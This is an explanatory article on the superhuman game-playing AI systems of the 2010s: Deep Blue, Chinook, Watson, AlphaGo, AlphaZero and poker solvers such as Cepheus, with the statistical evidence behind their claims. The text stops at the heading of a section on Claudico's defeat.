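# Superhuman AI systems of the 2010s, and why they were rare and narrow

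## What counts as superhuman, and where machines stood in 2010

Despite heavy investment in the 2010s, only a few machine-learning systems outperformed the best people in the world at the tasks their makers built them for, and nearly all of those tasks were games. The best known is AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind. Others played poker, chess and video games. Which systems surpassed the best humans, and why so few did, depends partly on what "superhuman" means and partly on earlier progress, as computers had been beating champions at board games since the 1990s.

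### Superhuman, human parity, human baseline

A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best humans under stated rules. By this standard, a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, so being superhuman at a task does not show that a system has general intelligence.

Human parity is a weaker claim than superhuman performance. It means that the system's score is statistically level with that of a chosen group of people, who may or may not be experts. The human score used for comparison is called the human baseline. A weak baseline makes the machine look better than it is, which was a persistent problem with the Atari video-game results of the 2010s.

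One common scale has five levels:

- optimal: no player of any kind could do better
- super-human: better than all humans
- high-human: better than most humans
- par-human: about as good as most humans
- sub-human: worse than most humans

The scale has no category for a program about as good as the world champion, which is an awkward omission. An older scale used by games researchers does have one. *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013) separates "over champion" (definitely better than the best human) from "world champion" (equal to the best) and "grand master" (better than most).

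On any scale, whether a system counts as superhuman depends on the comparison group, the time allowed and the rules. By 1994 a good chess program on a personal computer could beat nearly everyone who played the game, which makes it high-human. In August of that year one such program, ChessGenius, knocked the world champion Garry Kasparov out of a London tournament in which each side had 25 minutes per game. It was perhaps superhuman at fast chess, though the evidence is only two games. With normal tournament time Kasparov was still the stronger player, and in February 1996 he beat Deep Blue, IBM's far more powerful chess machine, by 4–2. An upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½, the first match victory by a computer over a reigning world chess champion, as Peterson (1997) reported in *Silicon Champions of the Game*. If the rules let the human consult a chess program, the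 date is later still, because machines alone did not surpass such teams until about 2017.

Even Deep Blue's 1997 victory was narrower than its fame suggests. It won two games, lost one and drew three, so losing one of the games it won would have reversed the match score.

### The Elo rating

Where players have a longer record, the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, then

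P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of zero, the formula gives one half. With a gap of 230 points, it gives 1/(1 + 10^(−230/400)), or about 0.79, so the stronger player should win about 79% of the time. In games with draws, the formula gives the expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half. The formula uses only the gap between ratings, so a rating from one pool of players means little in another.

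The Elo formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6, or 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points. Six games are too few to distinguish a lead of that size from no lead.

### How a program comes to play well

Chess, checkers and Go are games of perfect information because every player sees the whole state of play. Poker is not, because each player holds hidden cards. Backgammon falls somewhere between, since nothing is hidden, but the dice make the future uncertain.

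Tree search is the natural method for playing a game of perfect information. The program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each reply to that, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. The tree grows quickly. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives about 35 legal moves for a typical position in chess and about 250 in Go. Looking four half-moves ahead therefore means examining about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. Because the search has to stop well before the end of the game, the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further. In chess, simply counting the pieces works surprisingly well.

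For decades, programmers usually wrote the numbers in that formula themselves, often with an expert's help. Reinforcement learning is another way to set them. It trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, for instance +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program acts, receives its reward, and adjusts the numbers so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, is the clearest early case. At its core was a small neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable weights, which took in a board position and put out an estimate of the result. It trained by self-play, meaning that the same network chose the moves for both sides. The weights began as random numbers, so the first games were awful and could drag on for thousands of moves, against 50 or 60 in a normal human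 game. After every move the program changed its weights by a rule that Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives as

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t

Here w stands for the weights, Y(t) for the estimate at move t, and ∇Y(k) for the direction in which to shift the weights to raise the estimate at move k. The constant α sets the size of the step. If the position looks better after a move than it did before, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the rule raises it. It also raises the estimates before that one, by amounts that shrink according to λ, a number between 0 and 1. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The program learned with no other factual check on its estimates.

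This kind of training takes an enormous number of games, so it needs a simulator, a program that reproduces the task and lets the system practise far faster than it could in the real world. A backgammon simulator is trivial because it needs only a board, the rules and random numbers for the dice. The last version of TD-Gammon trained on about 1.5 million games, which would take a person playing 20 games a day about 200 years. Tesauro noted in 1995 that it may not be possible to simulate everything in robot control or financial trading, and that a market supplies only a fixed stock of past data.

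### What machines had won before 2010

Backgammon shows why a win over a champion proves little by itself. In 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one in a short match. Berliner analysed the games and concluded that Villa had played better but the dice had favoured the machine. TD-Gammon was much stronger, yet it has a worse record against top players. Tesauro reports a net loss of 13 points over 51 games for the first version, 7 points over 38 games for the second, and a single point over 40 games for version 2.1. In 1998 a later version lost a 100-game match to the world champion Malcolm Davis by eight points. Those are tiny margins in a game with this much luck. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, thought the program judged positions far better than he did, and experts changed how they played several opening rolls because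 of it. The match results can fairly be read as showing that TD-Gammon was on a par with the very best humans. It may have been superhuman, but the games do not establish that.

With only the raw board as input, TD-Gammon learned to play at a strong intermediate level. It came close to the champions after Tesauro added a shallow search and features he had designed by hand, such as measures of how well one player was blocking the other.

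The checkers program Chinook, from the University of Alberta, relied on deep search, an evaluation function written and tuned by hand, and a database with the exact result of every position with eight or fewer pieces. In 1990 it played an exhibition match against Marion Tinsley, who lost only seven games in a 45-year career. Tinsley won by one game to none, with 13 draws (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996, *CHINOOK*). The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for a human title, so the parties set up a separate man-machine championship. Tinsley won it in 1992 by four games to two. In the 1994 rematch, he withdrew because of ill health after six draws, and the title passed to Chinook. *World Checkers Champion* (Schaeffer, 2019) calls this the first human world championship won by a program in any game. Chinook did win the title, but it never outscored Tinsley in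 a match.

The later evidence also seems mixed. When its makers retired Chinook in 1997, its rating was about 200 points above the best human's, which corresponds to an expected score of 76% under the Elo formula. But it had scored only 52% in its 1995 title defence, with one win and 31 draws. Strong checkers players draw so often that even a much better player has trouble showing it. Schaeffer's team settled the matter in 2007 by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and finding a strategy that secures one, which took machine play from superhuman to optimal.

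Machines won more clearly at Othello, where Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none in 1997. Buro chose which patterns of discs the program used, but the more than one million weights on those patterns came from a statistical fit to positions from earlier games, many of them self-play. So Logistello learned, though with a much simpler method than a neural network.

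People rightly remember Deep Blue for brute force, since its 480 special chips examined 200 million positions a second. Its designers built the evaluation function by hand from some 8,000 parts, but Plaat points out that they tuned the weights using a database of master games. Machine learning therefore arguably had a small share in the victory, though Deep Blue used no reinforcement learning or neural network.

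In 1997, Brian Sheppard's Scrabble program Maven lost two games to Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America. The next year it beat a team of the world champion and the runner-up by six games to three, then beat Logan by nine to five. Maven had perfect recall of the dictionary's 100,000 words, a large advantage that the rules allowed. It used hand-built routines to pick out promising moves, then simulated how play might continue after each.

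By 2010, machines had matched or passed the best humans at five classic games, but reinforcement learning had played a major role only in backgammon. The method was hard to apply to other games. Tesauro suspected that the dice had helped, because they forced the program into varied positions and ensured that every game ended. He warned that in a game without dice, a program learning by self-play might explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.

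Go was the obvious game in which machines still fell short of superhuman play. Nobody had found a fast formula for scoring a Go position, so the search-and-evaluate design that won at chess produced amateur play. A newer method based on random sampling had improved the programs, and Hsu puts the best ones at amateur first dan in 2010, roughly the level of a strong club player. That October, the organisers of the Computer Olympiad in Japan matched the champion Go program with an 11-year-old of first-dan rank, according to the International Computer Games Association's *Past Events* page. Even in March 2012, a program that beat a top professional had a four-stone head start. Poker was difficult for a different reason, because hidden cards rule out the plain tree search used in chess.

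### A borderline case: Watson

In February 2011 Watson, an IBM question-answering system, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Over two games it won $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. The clues were in ordinary English, full of puns and allusions, so the win seemed a much bigger step than another victory at a board game.

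The terms of the contest make the result hard to interpret. Watson received each clue as electronic text while the humans read it, and the producers left out clues that relied on sound or pictures. More important, only the first *Jeopardy!* contestant to press the buzzer gets to answer, and a machine that has settled on an answer presses with a speed and consistency that no human can match. Jennings and Rutter surely knew many of the answers they never got to give. The winnings therefore reflect both knowledge and reaction time, and two games are too few to separate their effects. Watson also wrongly answered "Toronto" in a category called "U.S. Cities". It was probably superhuman at *Jeopardy!* under the rules of that match, but the match did not test whether it was better than the best humans at answering questions.

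### Kinds of evidence

Tesauro ran into the basic problem of measurement early on. Games against another program can run to many thousands and give accurate statistics, but those are hard to translate into human terms. Games against human masters mean more and usually number a few dozen. The claims about systems of the 2010s rest on evidence of several kinds, with different strengths:

- Matches against champions establish that a system can beat a particular person under particular conditions. They are short, and the human has often had little chance to study the machine.
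- Long statistical trials, over thousands of hands or games, can separate skill from luck. They hold for the opponents who took part; in a few games a mathematical bound extends the result to every possible opponent.
- Public rankings pit a system against many players with different styles and place it within a whole population. A place near the top is still not the top.
- Benchmark scores allow comparison across many tasks, and are only as good as the human baseline.
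- Experiments that take away one ingredient, such as human game records or search, can identify what a win depended on.
- Tests under changed rules, or against opponents trained to find weaknesses, can expose failures that a high average score conceals.
- Forecasts record what experts expected and when. They are evidence about how surprising a result was, and only indirectly about what the machine could do.

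## Matches against champions at Go, chess and shogi

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues estimate that a Go game has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 moves and 80 turns for chess. That gives roughly 250^150, or 10^360, lines of play in Go and 35^80, or 10^123, in chess. No computer could search every line in either game, so size alone does not explain why machines won at chess in 1997 and not at Go. The bigger obstacle was judging positions. Counting pieces does not work in Go, because all stones are alike and a stone's value depends on the stones around it and on fights that may be many moves away.

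The best Go programs of the early 2010s used a random-sampling method called Monte Carlo tree search. To estimate who was winning, a program played many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and averaged the results. It spent more of these games on the moves that had done well so far. But the games were badly played, so their results were often a poor guide to who was winning.

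### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. DeepMind began with a policy network, which takes in a position and puts out a probability for every legal move. The training data were about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on KGS, an online Go server. Each update made the human's actual move a little more probable:

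Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

Here σ stands for the network's weights, s for the position and a for the move the human chose. After three weeks of training, the network picked the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier result.

A network trained this way copies people, including their mistakes. The team therefore made a second copy and improved it by self-play, over about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The update was nearly the same as before, except that it multiplied each change by the result of the game, z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

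Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Training made every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. This also made good moves less likely when they occurred in lost games, but over enough games such errors average out. Drawing opponents from a pool of past versions kept the network from adapting to a single opponent, which was part of Tesauro's earlier worry about self-play. The improved network beat the copying network in more than 80% of games. Without lookahead, it won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulated games per move.

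The next stage was a value network, which takes in a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play over 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on.

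During a real game, AlphaGo builds a search tree from the current position. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the largest value of

Q + u, where u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. Suppose the policy network gives one move 40% and another 10%. At first, the bonus u is four times as large for the 40% move. After nine visits to that move, its bonus has shrunk to a tenth of its original size, so the untried 10% move now has the larger bonus. The search follows the network's suggestions at first, then relies increasingly on the results of its simulations.

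When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a very fast, crude policy plays the game out to a result z. The score is

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

with λ set to 0.5, so that each counts for half. The program passes this score back up the tree, repeats the process many times, and finally plays the move it has visited most.

The search worked better with the original network, which copied human moves, than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The finished program therefore used self-play mainly to train its value network, and a network trained on human games still suggested which moves to search.

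### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, after giving it a four-stone head start. In 2012, a program needed the same head start to beat a top professional.

In October 2015 a larger version of AlphaGo, running on many machines, played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each side had an hour plus overtime. They also played five informal games over the same five days, at 30 seconds a move, and Fan won two of them. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, so the match score was 5–0, though AlphaGo's record over all ten games was 8–2. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.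 The AlphaGo paper also claimed that the program "plays at the level of the strongest human players", but the match could not establish this because Fan ranked far below the top professionals, who are 9 dan.

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much harder opponent. Before the match in Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind enlarged AlphaGo's networks and retrained the value network on games played by the full program, including its search. Lee (2024) recalls in *8 years later* that he expected an easy victory, but he lost four games to one.

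The most famous moment came in the second game. AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, according to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where the program needed it. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, and that Move 37 changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative." Much of this account comes from DeepMind itself, since Hassabis is its co-founder and the quotation is from Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*. Still, Move 37 is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than copy people, because its training on human games would have steered it away from a move that professionals found so strange. It is weak evidence of how often AlphaGo would beat Lee, since a player can make a brilliant move and lose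 the next game.

A new version of AlphaGo, called Master, appeared online in January 2017 and won 60 games out of 60 against top professionals. In May it played Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, and won all three games.

### What a short match proves

If two players are equally strong, each game is a coin toss. Go games under these rules cannot be drawn, because the points White receives for moving second include a half point. Five games can therefore turn out in 2^5 = 32 ways. A given player wins exactly four games in 5 of those ways and all five games in 1, so the chance of winning at least four is 6/32, or about 19%. The same calculation for the other matches gives the following.

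| Opponent | Date | Score | Chance that an equal player does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui (formal games) | October 2015 | 5–0 | 1/32, about 3% |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4–1 | 6/32, about 19% |
| Top professionals online | January 2017 | 60–0 | 1/2^60, about one in 10^18 |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3–0 | 1/8, about 13% |

If AlphaGo and Lee were equally strong, AlphaGo would still win at least four of five games about 19% of the time, which is too often to rule out that they were equals. This is not the same as a 19% probability that they were equals. A 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's true chance of winning a game against Lee runs from about 28% to over 99%. Short matches can also fail to show that a player is stronger. A program with a 75% chance of winning each game would win at least four out of five only 63% of the time.

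The games against Ke Jie are even weaker evidence when taken alone, despite his ranking and his loss in every game. The online games are stronger evidence. If Master had won less than 95% of such games on average, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. A 95% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 500 Elo points. However, online games usually leave less time to think than title matches do, which helps a computer, and the 60 games were against many different people who had little chance to prepare for this opponent. The 60–0 result is still strong evidence about ordinary play against the best professionals, although people did beat strong Go programs in later years by looking for their weaknesses.

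### AlphaGo Zero

Master had learned from human games before it began to play against itself. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games. It has a single neural network, which starts with random weights and outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the game's result, v.

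1. The current best network plays 25,000 games against itself. For every move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search counts how often it visited each move and turns the counts into a new list of probabilities, π.
2. The program stores each position along with π and the eventual winner, z.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
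4. The new network plays 400 games against the current best. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

The third step minimises the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner is far off. The second is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The third penalises large weights θ, which makes memorising less likely. The loop works because searching usually finds better moves than the network alone suggests. The network is trained to suggest those moves immediately, which improves the next search, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the crude playouts and used only the value estimate to judge positions.

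Go has no dice to vary the training games, so DeepMind added randomness. For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program chose each move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. Throughout the game, it also added noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search would sometimes explore moves it would otherwise ignore.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go "without human knowledge" in the sense that it was given no human games, opening theory or hand-written advice on good moves. Its designers did give it the exact rules, a perfect way of scoring finished games, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. They also chose a type of network suited to grids.

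After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time limits of the Seoul match. The Elo formula gives an infinite gap for a perfect score, but by the same reasoning as for the 60 online games, 100 straight wins suggest a true win rate of at least 97%, or a lead of about 600 points. The older version ran on 48 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks), and AlphaGo Zero ran on four.

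The team then trained a larger network for 40 days, over 29 million games, and matched it against Master. It won by 89 games to 11. Solving the Elo formula for the gap gives

d = 400 · log10(0.89 / 0.11) ≈ 363 points

In a separate tournament at five seconds per move, the two programs earned ratings of 5,185 and 4,858. The 327-point gap predicts a score of 87%, so the two measurements agree well. The absolute ratings are less reliable. Silver and colleagues included the games against Fan Hui and Lee in their calculation because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo come out unrealistically high. A newer version can beat an older one more easily than it can beat an unrelated opponent of the same strength, since it may have learned exactly where the older version goes wrong.

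### Why superhuman Go dates from 2017

AlphaGo's win over Lee in March 2016 does not show that it was better than the best humans, though many people date superhuman Go to that month. Five games leave too much room for luck, as the 19% figure shows. Lee won his 18 titles over his whole career, so they do not establish that he was the best player in the world that spring.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI surpassed the best human players in 2017. She accepts that AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in a three-game match that May does not prove that it was better than he was. But AlphaGo Zero then beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. So if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half.

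The 11% threshold comes from the Elo scale. A player who wins 11% of games is 363 points behind the opponent, and AlphaGo Zero was 363 points ahead of the May version, so if the May version had an 11% chance of beating Ke in each game, AlphaGo Zero would be level with him. This threshold is very low, since a program with that chance would win three games in a row only about once in 750 attempts. Silver and Hassabis (2017) confirm in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program that beat Ke was the Master version, which AlphaGo Zero beat by 89 games to 11.

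The argument's weak point is that it adds up gaps from different pairings, as if strength were a single number. Programs and people can have different weaknesses, and the warning about ratings inflated by self-play applies here too. But the margin is so large that the conclusion would probably hold even after a large correction. Grace does not mention the 60 online wins, which are more direct evidence for 2017 because they don't require a chain of comparisons. AlphaGo may well have been better than every human in March 2016, but the evidence for that came the following year.

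### AlphaZero and the Stockfish dispute

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied nearly the same loop to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Chess and shogi games can end in draws, so the network estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning. The designers also stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, since pawns move in only one direction. Otherwise the settings were nearly identical for all three games. The team trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go.

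Computers had been beating the best humans at chess for two decades, so another win over a grandmaster would have proved little. DeepMind instead matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for programs. Stockfish used traditional search and a hand-built evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games in the first match, drew 72 and lost none. It played white in 25 of its wins. The score of 64–36 corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

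Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published a long comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, with several complaints:

- Each side had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into recognising critical moments and spending extra time on them, which was useless under this rule. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported the same objection from another critic.
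- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran on 64 threads, meaning 64 searches in parallel, far more than anyone had properly tested.
- It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which Romstad thought much too small for that many threads.

Romstad predicted many more draws under normal conditions. He did not dispute that AlphaZero was superhuman, and he added that DeepMind could have made it stronger with more work. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained about the hardware, comparing AlphaZero's machine to a supercomputer and Stockfish's to his laptop. Both comparisons were exaggerated. AlphaZero had used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games but only four to play the match, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads, more than most laptops can run.

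The complaint about Stockfish's memory is easy to test. In the TalkChess thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a user reported 1,000 quick games between two copies of Stockfish, one with 1/128 as much memory for stored positions. Having less memory lowered its rating by about 11 Elo points. The test is only a rough guide because it used shorter games and much less memory than the match did, but it suggests that memory explains a small part of AlphaZero's 100-point lead.

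DeepMind answered most of the objections a year later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, which let Stockfish manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the engine championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against one with a strong library of opening moves, and from a range of set opening positions.

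The critics were right to question the size of the win. In the second match, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57%, which halved its lead to about 52 Elo points, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. The matches differed in several ways at once, so it is impossible to say how much each complaint mattered. The second match still leaves almost no doubt that AlphaZero was stronger, because the 1,000 games put its true score between about 56% and 59% with 95% confidence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with nearly the same score, but they played only six games, for which the same rough calculation gives a range of about 30% to 85%.

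Hardware remains the only complaint that has not been fully answered. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero was designed for them, so no machine would have been neutral. The best available check is to vary the thinking time. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, but McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, notes that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, so with a tenth of the time AlphaZero won while examining one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

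None of these games were against people. AlphaZero beat a chess program that was itself far better than any human, so we can infer that AlphaZero was superhuman at chess too. This is the same kind of inference as Grace's, and it is safe here because chess programs had been extending their lead over human champions for 20 years.

### Shogi and Go

Shogi is harder for computers than chess. The board is larger, and players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so the number of possible moves stays high until the end. Machines overtook the best humans much later than in chess, but still without AlphaZero. In the spring of 2017, a program called Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Satō, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. An equal player would win both games a quarter of the time, so this match is also weak evidence. But Silver and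 colleagues wrote that the strongest shogi programs in general had recently defeated human champions, so 2017 is a reasonable date for when machines overtook the best humans.

The shogi programs worked like Stockfish, with a fast search and a great deal of specialised tuning. AlphaZero played Elmo, which had won the 2017 world championship for shogi programs, and won 91.2% of the games. That is a lead of about 400 Elo points, far bigger than its lead in chess. The difference may be partly because chess has so many draws, which narrow rating gaps, and partly because people had spent much less effort on perfecting shogi programs.

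In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, which corresponds to a lead of about 78 Elo points. DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had become the strongest player in history at all three games, but the published results did not establish this for Go. AlphaZero had played a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 700,000 steps. A stronger version, which had beaten Master by 89 games to 11, had trained for 3.1 million steps with a network twice as deep, and DeepMind reported no match between it and AlphaZero.

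## Poker matches and mathematical bounds on poker play

AlphaGo and AlphaZero searched ahead from the current position and scored the positions they reached. That works in Go because, with perfect play, a position is won or lost no matter how the players reached it. In poker, the same bet with the same cards can be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on what the opponent believes.

A poker player who bets only with the best possible hands earns little from them, because a sensible opponent always folds. Those bets earn more if the player sometimes bluffs with a weak hand, but an opponent will soon start calling someone who bluffs constantly. So the right play with one hand depends on how the player would have acted with every other hand, and good play has to mix actions at random in the right proportions.

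Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built several of the poker programs described below, use rock-paper-scissors to show how ordinary search goes wrong. Player 1 chooses in secret, then player 2 chooses. Player 1 looks one move ahead and assumes player 2 will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of zero under this assumption, so the search could choose rock every time. A real opponent would switch to paper, and the value of rock would drop to −1.

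### Nash equilibrium and regret

The usual goal in such games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better on average by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time.

Two-player poker is zero-sum, meaning that one player's winnings are the other's losses. If one player follows an equilibrium strategy, the opponent can do no better than to follow one too, and any money the opponent loses by deviating goes to the player. So if the players take turns in the better seat, someone following an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to anyone. They may not win either, because some mistakes go unpunished. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move one-third of the time only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, many mistakes do lose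 money against equilibrium play.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is the average amount a perfect opponent could win against the strategy, beyond the value of the game. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 1/4, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

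Regret matching is a simple way to approach an equilibrium through self-play. After each game, the program updates a running total for every action a:

R(a) ← R(a) + u(a) − u

Here u is the payoff it received, and u(a) is what action a would have earned against the same choice by the opponent. In the next game, it picks each action with probability proportional to that action's total regret R(a), ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, it picks at random.

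Suppose Ann opens with rock and Bob with paper, so Ann loses 1. Paper would have earned her 1 more and scissors 2 more. Her regrets are now 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, so she next plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If she plays scissors and Bob plays rock, rock would have earned her 1 more and paper 2 more. Her total regrets are then 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so she next plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/3.

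Bob is doing the same. If Ann favours paper for long, Bob's regret for scissors builds up, he plays more scissors, and that pushes Ann back towards rock. Their strategies may keep changing from game to game, but each option's average share over all the games approaches one third. In any two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets shrink to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

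A hand of poker involves many decisions, and counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, applies the same idea to each of them. The program keeps separate totals for every information set, which is everything a player can see at the moment of choosing: the player's own cards, the cards on the table and the bets so far. At each information set I, the update is

R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + π(I) · [v(I, a) − v(I)]

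The bracket is the expected gain from taking action a instead of following the current mix. The weight π(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if the player always chose the actions leading there. The method is called counterfactual because of this assumption. The program can calculate these hypothetical results because it plays both sides and has access to both strategies. Reducing the regret at every information set also reduces it for the game as a whole. CFR learns from self-play and a numerical reward, as AlphaGo Zero did, though its basic form uses a table of numbers instead of a neural network.

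### Cepheus and what a bound establishes

The first big success for this method was in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt over four rounds of betting. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb large.

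*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, January 2015) announced that the program Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Cepheus used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) that *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits to a hobbyist, Oskari Tammelin. CFR+ differs mainly in resetting negative regrets to zero after each round. Under CFR, an action with a total regret of −50 that began to gain 1 per round would have to wait 50 rounds to be tried again, whereas CFR+ tries it again straight away.

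The game has about 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after removing symmetries, such as swapping hearts for spades. Bowling, Burch and colleagues made 1,579 passes over the whole game in 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, according to their extended account (2017). The finished strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand.

To show how small this is, the team imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so the standard error of the lifetime average is

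5,000 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.64 mbb

Even this opponent would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play if its edge were smaller than 1.64 × 0.64, or about 1.05 mbb. The largest possible edge against Cepheus is below that threshold, so Cepheus's play is optimal for practical purposes, as machine checkers has been since 2007.

No match could establish as much. A match tests a program against the people who turn up, playing as they happen to play that week. The bound covers every possible opponent, including ones who have studied the complete strategy. Older programs from the same group at the University of Alberta show how misleading match results can be:

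| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent (mbb per hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat a group of professionals in 2008, but a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb per hand from it. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, so it would have looked like an improvement based on matches alone, even though it was almost twice as exploitable.

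Other researchers later found a gap in the proof that CFR+ converges, and *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired it. The result for Cepheus did not depend on that proof, because the team computed the best possible reply to the finished strategy and measured how much that reply won.

### Claudico's defeat

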